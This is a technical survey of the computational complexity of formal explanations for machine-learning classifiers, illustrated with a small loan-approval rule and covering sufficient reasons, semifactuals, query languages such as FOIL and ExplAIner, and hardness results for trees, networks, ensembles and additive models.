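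Borderline cases are still a problem because the algorithm estimates each share by sampling. Subercaseaux and colleagues avoid them by choosing a threshold δ* at random between δ − ε and δ + ε, so it is unlikely to fall very close to any of the shares. With probability at least 1 − γ, where γ is now the permitted chance of failure, the algorithm returns a minimum δ*-sufficient reason. Its running time grows roughly as d/(ε²γ²). A bank that must not fall below δ can set a slightly higher target.

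The computation takes polynomial time but is slow. Subercaseaux and colleagues say it is already demanding with 500 features, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, for which their formula gives more than a hundred million random completions per step. A small change in the threshold can also greatly change the length of the answer. In the model with 1,000 features, raising the threshold from 0.999999 to 1 adds 250 features.

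The ranking also depends on all open features being equally likely to be present. Suppose 99% of applicants have an income, while each of the other features is still present with probability 1/2. For applicant A, fixing the income still gives a probability of 5/8. Fixing the contract gives 0.99, because an applicant with a contract needs only an income. The contract is now the better choice, although it has the smaller weight. Subercaseaux and colleagues leave such distributions as an open problem.

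*Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) gives an algorithm that works for any model with yes/no features and only needs to run the model on inputs of its choice. In exchange, the guarantee is weaker in two ways. The algorithm has to succeed only for most inputs, and the length of its answer depends on the *average* size of the smallest exact reason across all inputs, rather than the size of the smallest reason for the input being explained. This avoids the hardness results, which concern the worst input and its own smallest reason.

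The algorithm builds only one path of a decision tree that imitates the model, because the whole tree could be enormous. At each step, it picks the feature that, once known, makes the output most stable when the remaining features change at random. It then follows the branch that matches the instance. The features on the path form the explanation, and the algorithm checks them by sampling before it returns them. A tree that disagrees with the model on at most 0.25% of inputs is enough to get reasons that hold for 95% of completions on 90% of inputs.

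An individual applicant may still receive no explanation, or a long one when a single feature would be enough. For a parity model, the average exact reason contains every feature, so the bound on length is useless. But when the average is small, the length does not depend on the total number of features. Anchors has no such guarantee, and Blanc and colleagues note that its greedy search can return nearly all the features even when the average is two.

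*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) offers a guarantee for every instance, but its explanation is a weighted sum of at most k features rather than a set of features. The sum exactly reproduces the model's output for the applicant. For example, an applicant with an interest rate of 8% might learn that a low debt ratio subtracted 3 points and a short credit history added 11. For a classifier, the explanation's error is the probability that the model decides differently for a random input with the same weighted sum. Minimising this error for a neural network is NP^PP-hard.

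They therefore minimise something easier, the average squared difference between the weighted sum and the model's output over random inputs near the applicant. Each feature keeps the applicant's value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), so a larger σ keeps the inputs closer. The k features in the sum all keep their values with probability at least (1 + e^(−σ))^(−k), and all such inputs have the same sum as the applicant. The inputs with that sum therefore make up at least this share of the neighbourhood, which gives the bound

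error of the explanation ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k · average squared difference.

For five features, the factor is 32 if the inputs are uniformly random, 4.8 if σ = 1 and 1.3 if σ = 3. Koriche and colleagues tested two methods, one using an exact solver and the other a fast iterative algorithm, on neural networks for 16 data sets with k = 5 and σ = 1. On the eight classification data sets, the solver's average squared differences were between 0.10 and 0.22. Multiplying these by 4.8 gives bounds from about one half to more than 1, which provide very little assurance for a yes/no decision. The bounds are much better for models that predict a number, where the differences were at most 0.023.

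For five features out of 100 and a tolerance of 0.1, the proof also requires about 2.9 million samples, but the experiments used only 5,000. At these settings, the proof allows the fast algorithm's result to be about 500 times worse than the solver's, but the measured difference was at most 6%. The fast algorithm took at most 0.14 seconds, even with 1,652 yes/no features. The solver proved its answer optimal for every input with up to 69 features, but for only two of the 60 inputs with 149 or more. An applicant who wants proof can rely only on the guarantees, even though the methods perform much better in practice.

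### Explaining one decision or the average decision

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz) treats all these notions as the single problem of finding a smallest set S of features with v(S) ≥ δ, where the *value function* v gives each set a number between 0 and 1. For a sufficient reason, v(S) is the share of inputs agreeing with the instance on S that have the same output. For a contrastive reason, it is the share of inputs agreeing with the instance outside S that have a different output. The sufficient value of S and the contrastive value of the remaining features therefore add up to 1. For example, fixing A's income preserves the approval in 5/8 of cases, so varying the other three features reverses it in 3/8.

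Both functions also have *global* versions, which average v(S) over all instances. This average never falls when we add a feature, although v(S) can fall for an individual instance. We can see this among the eight possible applicants with an income when we add the contract to the features we fix.

| Applicants with an income | Number | Same decision, income fixed | Same decision, income and contract fixed |
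|---|---|---|---|
| with a contract, approved | 4 | 5/8 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 5/8 | 1/4 |
| no contract, rejected | 3 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| average | 8 | 17/32 | 13/16 |

B's share falls, but the others gain more than B loses. In general, the average doesn't fall, because it measures how often two random applicants with the same fixed features receive the same decision, and splitting a group by another feature never makes its parts less uniform on average.

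Deletion therefore works again. Over all 16 inputs, fixing income and contract gives an average of 0.91. With δ = 0.9, a greedy algorithm that starts with all four features and repeatedly drops the least useful one removes savings and record, then stops. *Unifying Formal Explanations* proves that this method finds a subset-minimal global reason in polynomial time for any model that is fast to run, if the input distribution comes from a fixed data set. For neural networks and tree ensembles, the corresponding task for a single instance is NP-hard.

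Contrastive and sufficient reasons differ more when the goal is to find the smallest one. If the features are independent, the average for contrastive reasons is *submodular*, meaning that a feature adds less when the set is larger. An algorithm that starts with an empty set and keeps adding the most useful feature then finds a global contrastive reason that exceeds the smallest one in size by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of data points. For sufficient reasons, a feature adds *more* when the set is larger, and the factor has an extra term that depends on the strength of this effect.

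For a single instance, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any bounded approximation factor unless P = NP, even if the data set contains only one point. To see why for contrastive reasons, suppose the instance is all zeros and the data point is all ones. Choosing which features to copy from the data point is then the same as choosing a truth assignment, so finding a choice that changes a network's output is as hard as satisfiability. For sufficient reasons, the theorem can rule out only factors that stay fixed as the number of features grows, because the whole instance is always a sufficient reason.

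The global answer is easier to find, but it cannot replace an explanation of one decision. Income and contract describe the loan rule well on average. But B was approved without a contract, and B's values for these two features lead to approval in only 1/4 of cases.

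## What other questions can be asked, and can one language express them?

The bank approved applicant A, who may want to know how much could go wrong before the decision changed, or whether their savings made any difference. Neither the smallest change nor a single sufficient reason answers these questions, so researchers have defined further queries and designed languages in which users can write their own.

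### How much can change without altering the decision?

People often explain an outcome by naming a change that would not have prevented it. In an example from Alfano and Greco (2025), Alice would have been late for the party even if she had not taken a taxi. An altered instance with the same output is called a *semifactual*. *Even if* (2022) describes a loan applicant whom the bank would have turned down even with $500 more a month and no second credit card. The applicant learns which efforts would be wasted, but not what to do instead.

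Artelt and colleagues note that semifactual explanations have no agreed formal definition. Alfano and Greco look for the largest change, because larger differences make the explanation more convincing. The *maximum change allowed* is the largest number of features in which an instance y can differ from x while M(y) = M(x). This definition suits features with a fixed list of values, such as yes/no features. If savings were an amount of money, an approved applicant could increase them without limit and stay approved.

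For applicant A, the maximum change allowed is 2. A still scores 5 without the clean record and the savings. A third change would have to remove the contract or the income, and the bank would then reject A.

Losing the income alone is enough for a rejection, so this number is not a safety margin. For applicant B the maximum is 3, since (1,1,0,0) also scores 5, but B has to make all three changes together. If B lost the clean record before getting a permanent contract, the bank would reject B. Only a sufficient reason guarantees that the other features can change in any combination without changing the decision.

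The largest change can also make an odd explanation. Applicant C would still be rejected after three changes, for example with a permanent contract but no clean record and no savings. C would learn more from the smaller semifactual that a permanent contract alone would not have helped.

Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2025), in *Even-if Explanations*, show that linear and tree-based models are strictly more interpretable than neural networks for "even if" queries, where "more interpretable" means that the queries are easier to compute. We can see why from the maximum change allowed:

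- **Decision trees (in P).** For each leaf with the same decision, we count the features on its path that would have to change and add all the features that the path doesn't test. The largest total is the answer. For B, the path "income, contract" requires one change and leaves two features untested, which gives 3.
- **Linear scores (in P).** We flip the features that cost the fewest points for as long as the decision stays the same. A has two points to spare, and the record and the savings cost one each.
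- **Neural networks (NP-complete).** Take a logical formula that is false when all its variables are 0. We build a network that outputs 1 for the all-zero input and for every assignment that satisfies the formula. Some other input has the same output as the all-zero input exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so the query is hard even for a change of one feature.

Several semifactuals can be equally large. C has two with three changes, (1,0,0,0) and (0,1,0,0). *Even-if Explanations* (2024), a preprint by Alfano and colleagues, lets users choose between them with rules such as "if there are no savings, prefer an income to a contract", which selects (1,0,0,0). According to the preprint, such preferences don't make it harder to decide whether an explanation exists. Checking that a given explanation is a best one is in coNP for free binary decision diagrams and linear scores, and coNP-complete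 for neural networks.

### Which features were needed, and which mattered at all?

A feature is *necessary* for a decision if every sufficient reason contains it. It is *relevant* if at least one subset-minimal sufficient reason contains it. Without the restriction to subset-minimal reasons, every feature would count as relevant, because the whole instance is always a sufficient reason.

| Applicant | Minimum change | Maximum change allowed | Necessary features | Relevant features |
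|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1,1,1,1) | 1 | 2 | income | all four |
| B (1,0,1,1) | 1 | 3 | income, record, savings | income, record, savings |
| C (0,0,1,1) | 1 | 3 | income | income |

Necessity is easy to check, even for a neural network. If some sufficient reason leaves out a feature, then all the other features together are also sufficient, because a sufficient reason stays sufficient when features are added. A yes/no feature is therefore necessary exactly when flipping it alone changes the output, which we can test by running the model once on the flipped input.

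Relevance is harder to express, because some features matter only in combination with others. Flipping A's savings alone doesn't change the decision, yet the savings belong to the reason {1,3,4}. Arenas and colleagues use this test in *EXPLAINER*: a feature is relevant exactly when some sufficient reason, minimal or not, stops being sufficient without it. The test is enough because, if W is such a reason, any subset-minimal sufficient reason inside W must contain the feature. Otherwise W without the feature would also be sufficient.

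For a decision tree, a program can list all the subset-minimal contrastive reasons in polynomial time, and a feature is relevant exactly when it appears in at least one of them. For a neural network, deciding whether a feature is relevant is in Σ₂ᵖ, as is the minimum sufficient reason query.

Both properties apply to a single decision rather than to the model. For example, the contract is irrelevant to B's approval, although it has the second-largest weight in the loan rule.

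### Why this applicant and not that one?

An applicant may also ask why the bank approved someone else and not them. B and C both have a clean record and savings but no permanent contract, and the bank approved only B. *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) defines an answer to such a question as three statements: one true of the first case, one true of the second, and a context true of both. Together with the context, the first statement must guarantee the first outcome, and the second statement must guarantee the second. The three statements must be as short as possible in total, and among equally short answers, the one with the longest context is preferred. For B and C, the answer is "B has an income, C has none, and both have a clean record and savings". Deciding whether an answer of at most a given length exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete when the outcomes are logical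 formulas.

In a variant of the problem, the program is given only one case and has to invent the other. Geibinger and colleagues describe a large white bird with webbed feet and a pouch under its beak, which a classifier labels a pelican. The smallest change that turns it into a seagull is removing the pouch and making the bird small. But the shortest *reasons* contrast the pouch with the features of a small, grey-winged bird that has no pouch. Inventing that bird changes three features instead of two, because "grey wing" is a shorter reason than "white body and webbed feet". Someone who asks for a contrast therefore has to specify whether they want the fewest changes or the shortest reasons.

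### The case for a query language

Researchers have usually given each new query its own definition, hardness proof and program. Arenas, Baez and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability*, argue that no single query suits every purpose and that a combination is often the most informative. They propose a language in which users state what they want to know, as in a database query, and the program determines how to compute the answer.

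Their language, FOIL (first-order interpretability logic), applies ordinary first-order logic to partial instances. Its formulas combine "and", "or", "not", "there is" (∃) and "for all" (∀) with only two basic relations:

- **Pos(x)** means that x is a complete instance and the model's output for it is 1.
- **x ⊆ y** means that y agrees with x on every feature that x fixes. For example, (1,⊥,⊥,⊥) ⊆ (1,0,1,1).

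To find out whether the bank ever approves anyone without a permanent contract, we can write

∃x (Pos(x) ∧ (⊥,0,⊥,⊥) ⊆ x).

The answer is yes, because of B. The formula for "y is a sufficient reason for x" is longer:

y ⊆ x ∧ Full(x) ∧ ∀z [(Full(z) ∧ y ⊆ z) → (Pos(z) ↔ Pos(x))].

In words, y is a part of x, x is a complete instance, and every complete instance z that contains y has the same output as x. Full(x) is shorthand for a formula that is true when no partial instance other than x contains x. To require a subset-minimal reason, we add the condition that no smaller part of y is a sufficient reason.

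FOIL can also express a simple test for bias, which checks whether changing only protected features, such as age or marital status, could alter a decision. If the type of contract were protected, the approval of (1,1,0,0) would count as biased, because the same applicant without a permanent contract scores only 3.

These formulas mean the same thing for every kind of model, but evaluating them can be difficult. The quantifiers range over all 3ⁿ partial instances. There are 81 for the loan rule, but far too many to list for an image. Arenas and colleagues found in 2021 that formulas using only "there is" are easy to evaluate on decision trees, but that evaluating even one fixed formula with both quantifiers can be NP-hard.

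### What FOIL cannot do

*EXPLAINER*, published in July 2026, proves two limits of FOIL. One is that no FOIL formula can define a *minimum* sufficient reason, even if all models are decision trees. FOIL can express whether one set of features contains another, but it has no general way to compare their sizes.

The proof uses a model that approves an applicant if all the features in either of two blocks are 1. For an applicant whose features are all 1, each block is a subset-minimal sufficient reason. The second block is a minimum sufficient reason if both blocks have 243 features, but not if it has 244 and the first has 243. A correct formula would have to distinguish these two models.

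To show that a formula with five nested quantifiers cannot distinguish the two models, logicians imagine a game of five rounds. In each round, one player picks a partial instance in one of the models, and the other player answers with a matching one in the other model. A pick divides a block into features set to 1, features set to 0 and open features. The second player can copy the sizes of the small parts exactly and hide the extra feature in a large one. At least one of the three parts contains a third or more of the block, so a block of 3⁵ = 243 features is enough for five rounds. The same argument works for formulas with more nested quantifiers if the blocks are larger.

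The other limit is the computation needed to evaluate a formula. Questions in Σ₂ᵖ switch once from "there is" to "for all", and each further switch leads to a higher level of the *polynomial hierarchy*. Arenas and colleagues prove that every level has a fixed FOIL formula that is hard for it on decision trees. In these formulas, two sides take turns setting groups of features, one trying to get an approval and the other a rejection. A program that makes a reasonable number of calls to a SAT solver cannot evaluate such formulas in general, unless the hierarchy collapses, which most theorists consider unlikely.

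### ExplAIner: more vocabulary, fewer quantifiers

Arenas and colleagues therefore designed ExplAIner, which can express more about sizes than FOIL but restricts how formulas combine quantifiers. It adds the relation x ⪯ y, which means that x fixes no more features than y. It also has two built-in checks on the model: AllPos(x) means that every completion of x has the output 1, and AllNeg(x) means that every completion has the output 0. The language has three layers.

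| Layer | What a formula may contain | Example | Cost of evaluating a fixed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | ⊆ and ⪯, with no reference to the model | "y fixes fewer features than z" | polynomial time |
| Quantified | also AllPos, AllNeg and "there is"; "for all" only over single feature values | "some sufficient reason for x fixes fewer features than y" | in NP, so one solver call |
| Full | quantified formulas joined by "and", "or" and "not" | "y is a minimum sufficient reason for x" | a fixed number of solver calls |

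Atomic formulas are easy to evaluate because their truth depends only on how many features have each combination of values. Two partial instances x and y have nine possible combinations per feature, such as "1 in x and open in y". For example, x ⊆ y holds exactly when no feature has a value in x but is open or has a different value in y.

In the quantified layer, a solver can search for the partial instances introduced by "there is", and the restricted "for all" adds only 2n cases, or eight for the loan rule. The test for relevant features fits into this layer because it only requires the existence of a sufficient reason that is no longer sufficient without the feature.

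The full layer allows "not", so a formula can express "there is no smaller sufficient reason", which is equivalent to "all smaller sets are insufficient". ExplAIner defines a minimum reason this way. But a formula cannot have an unrestricted "for all" inside a "there is", or the reverse, so it cannot express the alternating games that make FOIL so hard.

The number of solver calls depends on the formula, not on the size of the model. The same query takes as many calls for a tree with 10,000 nodes as for the loan tree, although each call may take much longer. More complicated formulas can need more calls, and no single limit covers all formulas.

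These results require a class of models for which AllPos and AllNeg take polynomial time. Decision trees and linear scores meet this condition, as do *d-DNNF circuits*, which are logical circuits where the inputs to an OR are never true together and the inputs to an AND share no features. Neural networks do not, because each check is coNP-complete for them. If a model is a list of clauses that must all be true, AllPos is easy and AllNeg is coNP-complete, but the guarantee still covers formulas that don't use AllNeg, including minimum change and maximum change allowed.

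### Opt-FOIL: finding an explanation

An ExplAIner formula can confirm that {1,2} is a minimum sufficient reason for A, but someone first has to propose {1,2}, and finding an answer can be harder than checking one. Arenas and colleagues give an ExplAIner formula for which no program can find answers on decision trees using polynomially many solver calls, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Searching for an answer means asking whether *there is* an x for which a "for all" statement is true, and the language does not allow that combination of quantifiers.

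Opt-FOIL avoids this by allowing only queries of the form

min[φ(x), ρ(y, z)],

where φ is a formula from the quantified layer that describes what counts as an explanation, and ρ is an atomic formula that describes when y is better than z. A program finds any explanation, then asks for a better one, and stops when none exists. For A's minimum sufficient reason, a run might look like this:

| Request to the solver | Answer |
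|---|---|
| any sufficient reason | (1,1,1,1) |
| one that fixes fewer than four features | (1,⊥,1,1) |
| one that fixes fewer than three | (1,1,⊥,⊥) |
| one that fixes fewer than two | none |

If ρ meant "is a proper part of" instead of "fixes fewer features than", the run would stop at (1,⊥,1,1), which is subset-minimal. Reversing an order turns a minimum into a maximum, so Opt-FOIL can also express the maximum change allowed.

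Arenas and colleagues prove that the number of improvements, which could in principle be exponential, is always polynomial, because atomic formulas treat all features alike. If two partial instances have equally many ones, zeros and open features, reordering the features turns one into the other. Suppose the second were better than the first. Applying the same reordering again would give a third that is better still, and repeating it would eventually lead back to the first, which would then have to be better than itself. A run therefore visits each combination of counts at most once. With 784 features there are 308,505 combinations, compared with 3⁷⁸⁴ partial instances. The number of improvements remains polynomial even if the order singles out particular features, for example to ignore gender when comparing explanations.

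Users can also combine queries. A common sufficient reason for applicants A and B has to satisfy the formula for both, and the answer is {1,3,4}. Another query finds a sufficient reason that doesn't contain a known one. If the bank tells A only about {1,3,4}, this query returns {1,2}.

### Running queries on actual trees

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2024), in *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees*, built a program for two earlier versions of these languages, which apply only to decision trees. It translates a query and a tree into a logical formula and passes the formula to a SAT solver. They report running times on the order of seconds for trees with thousands of nodes and hundreds of features. For the timing experiments, they trained the trees on random data with random labels and averaged each result over 24 data sets and eight instances. The time to find a subset-minimal sufficient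 reason depended strongly on tree size, while the time to find the maximum change allowed seemed to depend only on the number of features.

They also queried trees with 500 leaves, trained to recognise handwritten digits in black-and-white images of 784 pixels. For an image of a 3, adding one white pixel was enough to change the classification. For an image of an 8, all 784 pixels could be flipped without changing the classification, so the tree gave the same answer for the image's exact negative. This reveals something odd about the tree, though it isn't a plausible reason for the classification.

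The program handles every query in the paper but not every formula in the languages. The polynomial-time method for atomic formulas has constants too large for practical use, so the developers wrote a separate translation for each relation they needed. Users must also define their queries before compiling the program, and the program accepts only yes/no features and two classes.

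## How does the cost of an answer depend on the kind of model?

ExplAIner's guarantees hold for decision trees and linear scores but not for neural networks, and how much computation the basic queries take depends on the kind of model in a similar way. The table below adds two kinds of model to the earlier ones. A *tree ensemble*, such as a random forest, combines the votes of many decision trees. An *additive model* assigns points to each feature separately and compares the total with a threshold. Unlike in a linear score, the points can depend on the feature's value in any way, so a bank could give the most points to applicants in their forties.

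| Query | Decision tree or diagram | Linear score | Additive model, few values per feature | ReLU network | Tree ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | P | P | P | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Check sufficient reason | P | P | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

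The results for trees, linear scores and networks come from Barceló and colleagues, and those for additive models come from *Additive Models Explained*. The ensemble column comes from *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025), which credits the column's first two entries to earlier work by Ordyniak and colleagues.

Most of the table can be explained by the simple structure of decision trees and additive models. A decision tree divides the inputs into regions, one for each leaf. A program can go through the leaves to find the nearest region with the other decision, or to add up the sizes of the approving regions. A minimum sufficient reason is harder to find because the same few features have to rule out many leaves at once. In linear scores and additive models, each feature contributes its points regardless of the others, so a program can rank the features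 or set each one to its worst value. For these models, these methods answer every query in the table except counting.

Networks and tree ensembles have neither kind of simplicity. Both can represent any logical formula made of short clauses without becoming much larger than the formula, so questions about them are at least as hard as the same questions about such formulas.

Artelt and colleagues find much the same pattern in the wider literature. Counterfactuals are hard to compute for ensembles and for most single models, except decision trees, decision diagrams and monotonic classifiers. Linear scores count as monotonic classifiers because we can reword any feature with a negative weight, for example from "recent default" to "no recent default".

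### Cheaper queries as a measure of interpretability

People often say that trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks, but rarely define what they mean. Barceló and colleagues propose a definition based on the cost of queries. For a given query, they call one class of models *strictly more c-interpretable* than another (the "c" stands for complexity) if

- the query for the first class belongs to some complexity class K₁,
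- the query for the second class is hard for some complexity class K₂, and
- K₁ is strictly smaller than K₂.

Trees are strictly more c-interpretable than networks on all four queries in the table. For example, finding a minimum change is in P for trees but NP-hard for networks, and finding a minimum sufficient reason is in NP for trees but Σ₂ᵖ-hard for networks. Linear scores are strictly more c-interpretable than networks on three of the queries. The fourth, counting, is equally hard for both in general, but if all weights are small whole numbers, it is fast for linear scores and still #P-complete for networks.

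These results agree with the common opinion, but under this definition they could hardly have contradicted it. A linear score is a network without hidden layers, and a program can quickly translate any decision tree into a network of similar size. A fast method for networks would therefore also work for trees and linear scores. The only open question was whether networks are harder than the other two or equally hard.

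Linear scores are better than trees for finding minimum sufficient reasons but worse for counting, so neither is better overall. The advantage of linear scores disappears if the applicant accepts a subset-minimal reason, which can be found in polynomial time for both kinds of model. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on the choice of queries, and they leave developing one without this dependence to future work.

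### Six layers against 36

The hardness results for networks hold even for networks with only a few layers, so the classes in the table cannot distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues therefore use *parameterised complexity*, which describes how the running time depends on one chosen number in the input, here the number k of features that may change.

Vertex cover illustrates the favourable case. We pick an edge that no chosen node touches. One of its two endpoints must be in the cover, so we try both and continue in the same way. After k choices there are at most 2ᵏ cases, which is 1,024 for k = 10, even if the graph has a million nodes. Such a problem is *fixed-parameter tractable*, because k affects the number of cases but not the exponent of the graph's size. *Clique*, the problem of finding k nodes that are all neighbours of each other, appears to be worse.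 The obvious method tries every set of k nodes, so the exponent of the graph's size grows with k.

Theorists sort problems like clique into levels, W[1], W[2] and so on, according to the depth of the logical circuits that express them. Barceló and colleagues use a variant called W(Maj), whose circuits consist of majority gates. These gates output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1, so they resemble the units of a neural network. They prove that minimum change for networks with 3t + 3 layers is at least as hard as every problem at level t of W(Maj), and that it belongs to level 3t + 7.

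| t | Layers | Minimum change is at least as hard as | Minimum change belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | level 1 | level 10 |
| 3 | 12 | level 3 | level 16 |
| 11 | 36 | level 11 | level 40 |

If level 11 contains harder problems than level 10, the query is strictly harder for 36 layers than for 6. The theorem does not show whether the query is harder for 12 layers than for 6, because both cases could belong to level 10.

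Nobody has proved that the levels differ. They all coincide if P = NP, and they might coincide even if P ≠ NP. The theorem also applies only to minimum change, and only when the number of digits in each weight is at most roughly the logarithm of the number of neurons. It is a first sign that depth matters, but it doesn't help someone choose between two networks of ordinary depth.

### What happens when simple models vote?

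Bassan and colleagues ask whether an ensemble is hard to explain because it has many members, because the members are large, or because of the kind of model they are. The vertex cover example shows that the size of the members is not the cause. Its formula was

(a OR b) AND (b OR c) AND (c OR d).

We give each of the three clauses a small tree that uses only two tests and approves if the clause is true, then add two trees that always reject. A majority of the five trees approves only if all three clauses are true, so the smallest change from (0,0,0,0) is again the smallest cover. Bassan and colleagues prove that all the queries in the table stay hard for ensembles with members of constant size, whether the members are trees, linear models or networks. Their proof for minimum sufficient reasons also closes a gap in earlier arguments.

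Reducing the *number* of trees does help. We can choose one leaf from each tree and check whether the paths to these leaves are compatible. Compatible paths describe a region in which we know every tree's vote. With k trees of m leaves each, there are at most mᵏ combinations to check. Three trees with 100 leaves each give at most a million, which a computer can go through. A hundred trees with eight leaves each give about 10⁹⁰. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter. Their work is theoretical and doesn't measure how much accuracy this would lose.

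Finding a minimum sufficient reason is NP-hard even for a single tree. But if the number of trees is fixed, a program can use the regions to list all subset-minimal contrastive reasons in polynomial time. A SAT solver can then search for a minimum sufficient reason, which is the smallest set of features that includes at least one from each contrastive reason.

Limiting the number of linear models hardly helps, because finding the smallest change is already NP-hard with two. For example, one model can require a total of at least 14 and the other a total of at most 14. If both must approve, the total must be exactly 14, so finding an approved input is a subset sum problem, as with a linear context indicator. With five linear models, the minimum sufficient reason query is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

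The result for two linear models requires weights with many digits. If the weights are small whole numbers, a program can use a table with one cell for each pair of scores to find the smallest change. The difference between two trees and two linear models therefore depends partly on numerical precision.

Combining neural networks makes no difference to the complexity class, because a single network can contain all the members and count their votes.

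### Rules that are easy to read and hard to query

A *decision set* is a list of if-then rules with a default. The loan rule becomes "approve if income and contract; approve if income, record and savings; otherwise reject". Few models are easier to read, but Ordyniak and colleagues show that decision sets are harder to query than decision trees. Finding a subset-minimal sufficient reason is coNP-hard for a decision set, even if every rule has only a few conditions, but takes polynomial time for a decision tree.

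Checking a sufficient reason can be harder for a set of rules than for a decision tree, because rules can overlap in complicated ways. For example, the empty set is a sufficient reason for an approval only if the rules together cover every possible applicant. Checking each rule separately is not enough to determine this, and the problem is coNP-complete when each rule has three conditions. Trees avoid this problem because their leaves never overlap.

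Ordyniak and colleagues analyse 2,304 combinations of model, explanation problem and parameter. Their results identify which numbers have to be small for a query to become manageable:

- **For decision sets, a small number of rules is enough.** All the explanation problems they study are then fixed-parameter tractable.
- **For the smallest change, short rules and a small change are also enough.** To get an approved applicant rejected, we must break every rule that applies. We pick one of these rules and try breaking each of its conditions in turn. With three conditions per rule and at most four changes, there are at most 3⁴ = 81 cases. If the rules can be long, the problem is W[2]-hard, so a small change alone does not help enough.
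- **For tree ensembles, both the number of trees and the trees themselves must be small.** It is enough that each tree has few leaves of one kind, either approving or rejecting.

The result for tree ensembles has limited practical use. The proof turns the ensemble into a logical circuit and uses an algorithm that works well when the circuit has low rank-width, meaning that its wiring is close to a tree in shape. For five trees with two rejecting leaves each, the proof only guarantees a rank-width of at most 3·2¹⁰ = 3,072, and the running time can grow very quickly with rank-width. For a handful of trees, going through combinations of leaves, as Bassan and colleagues do, is much more direct.

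### Additive models

An additive model has the form

score = β₀ + β₁f₁(x₁) + ... + βₙfₙ(xₙ),

and approves if the score is at least 0. Each *component* fᵢ turns the value of one feature into a number. In the classic version, the components are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces, called splines. Newer versions use a small neural network or a set of boosted trees for each feature.

To find a smallest change or a minimum sufficient reason, a program needs only the highest and lowest number of points that each feature can contribute. If the feature is an age in whole years, the program can try every age. If the component that converts the feature into points is a spline, calculus gives the extremes. If the component is a neural network, the extremes can be hard to find even though the network has only one input. A whole number below 2³⁰ can encode 30 yes/no values, which the network can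 unpack and use to evaluate a logical formula. The network's highest output then shows whether the formula is satisfiable.

*Additive Models Explained* therefore finds that the answer depends on both the components and the feature values. The last column of the table concerns the whole model. It covers whether a feature is *redundant*, meaning that changing it never alters any decision.

| Feature values | Components | Minimum change | Minimum sufficient reason | Is a feature redundant? |
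|---|---|---|---|---|
| a few | any | P | P | coNP-complete |
| very many | splines | P | P | coNP-complete |
| continuous | splines | P | P | P |
| very many or continuous | networks or boosted trees | NP-complete | coNP-hard | coNP-complete |

Even in the last row, an additive model is easier to explain than an ordinary network. A solver finds the extremes of each component, and ranking the features then gives a minimum sufficient reason, so the query needs only polynomially many solver calls. For an ordinary network, the same query is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. A bank can also move from the last row to the first by grouping ages and incomes into bands, as many developers of additive models already do. The answers are then exact for the model with bands.

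Checking whether a feature is redundant is the only query that continuous values make easier. Suppose the bank's loan rule gains a fifth yes/no feature, worth half a point. The other features always add up to a whole number, so half a point never lifts a total from below 5 to 5, and the new feature is redundant despite its weight. To detect such redundancy in general, a program has to know which totals the other features can reach. If the features are continuous and both decisions are possible, the other features can bring the total as close to the threshold as we like, so any feature whose points vary can change the decision for some applicant.

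The threshold also makes it harder to compute *Shapley values*, which the popular tool SHAP estimates. Shapley values divide a prediction among the features by averaging what each feature adds over all the orders in which we could reveal them. If every feature is present with probability one half, applicant A's score of 7 is 3.5 points above average, and each feature contributes half its weight: 1.5 for income, 1 for the contract, and 0.5 each for the record and savings. For the bank's yes/no decision, each feature's contribution also depends on the other features, and computing Shapley values is #P-complete even when the score is linear.

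### Looking inside the network

All these queries treat the model as a function of its inputs. Some researchers instead look for a *circuit*, a part of a network that produces a certain behaviour by itself. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how hard such searches are. As with sufficient reasons, a claim about all inputs is much harder to check than a claim about one. We can check that a circuit gives the same output as the whole network on one input by running both. To see why checking all inputs is hard, suppose the network computes a logical formula and the circuit is a single unit that receives no input and always outputs 0. The circuit agrees with the network on every input exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

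### What if the assumptions are wrong?

An NP-complete query has no polynomial-time algorithm if P ≠ NP, which is still unproved. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) lists P versus NP among the questions AI has not solved. Some comparisons between models need a stronger assumption. For example, the minimum sufficient reason query is strictly easier for trees than for networks only if NP ≠ Σ₂ᵖ.

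Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives two arguments for P ≠ NP. The first is that many people have looked for a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem and failed. The second is that such an algorithm would solve *every* problem in NP quickly. The post, most of which was written two years earlier, calls the second argument more compelling, though not a proof. The events of October 2026 support that ranking, because researchers had also failed for decades to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis before OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted it within days of each other. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm without human input. The algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments.

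The entries in the comparison table did not rely on the hypothesis. They are statements about translations between problems, and the new algorithms still take more than polynomial time. Among the explanation results, only Weng and colleagues' statement about running times is clearly undermined.

The parameterised results have lost some of their support because the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. It implied that no algorithm could find a clique of k nodes with a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than k, so neither clique nor any W[1]-hard query could be fixed-parameter tractable. These conclusions may still hold because, as Computational Complexity points out, a false hypothesis can have true consequences. A fixed-parameter algorithm for the smallest change in an ensemble of k trees would still give one for clique, and nobody has found either.

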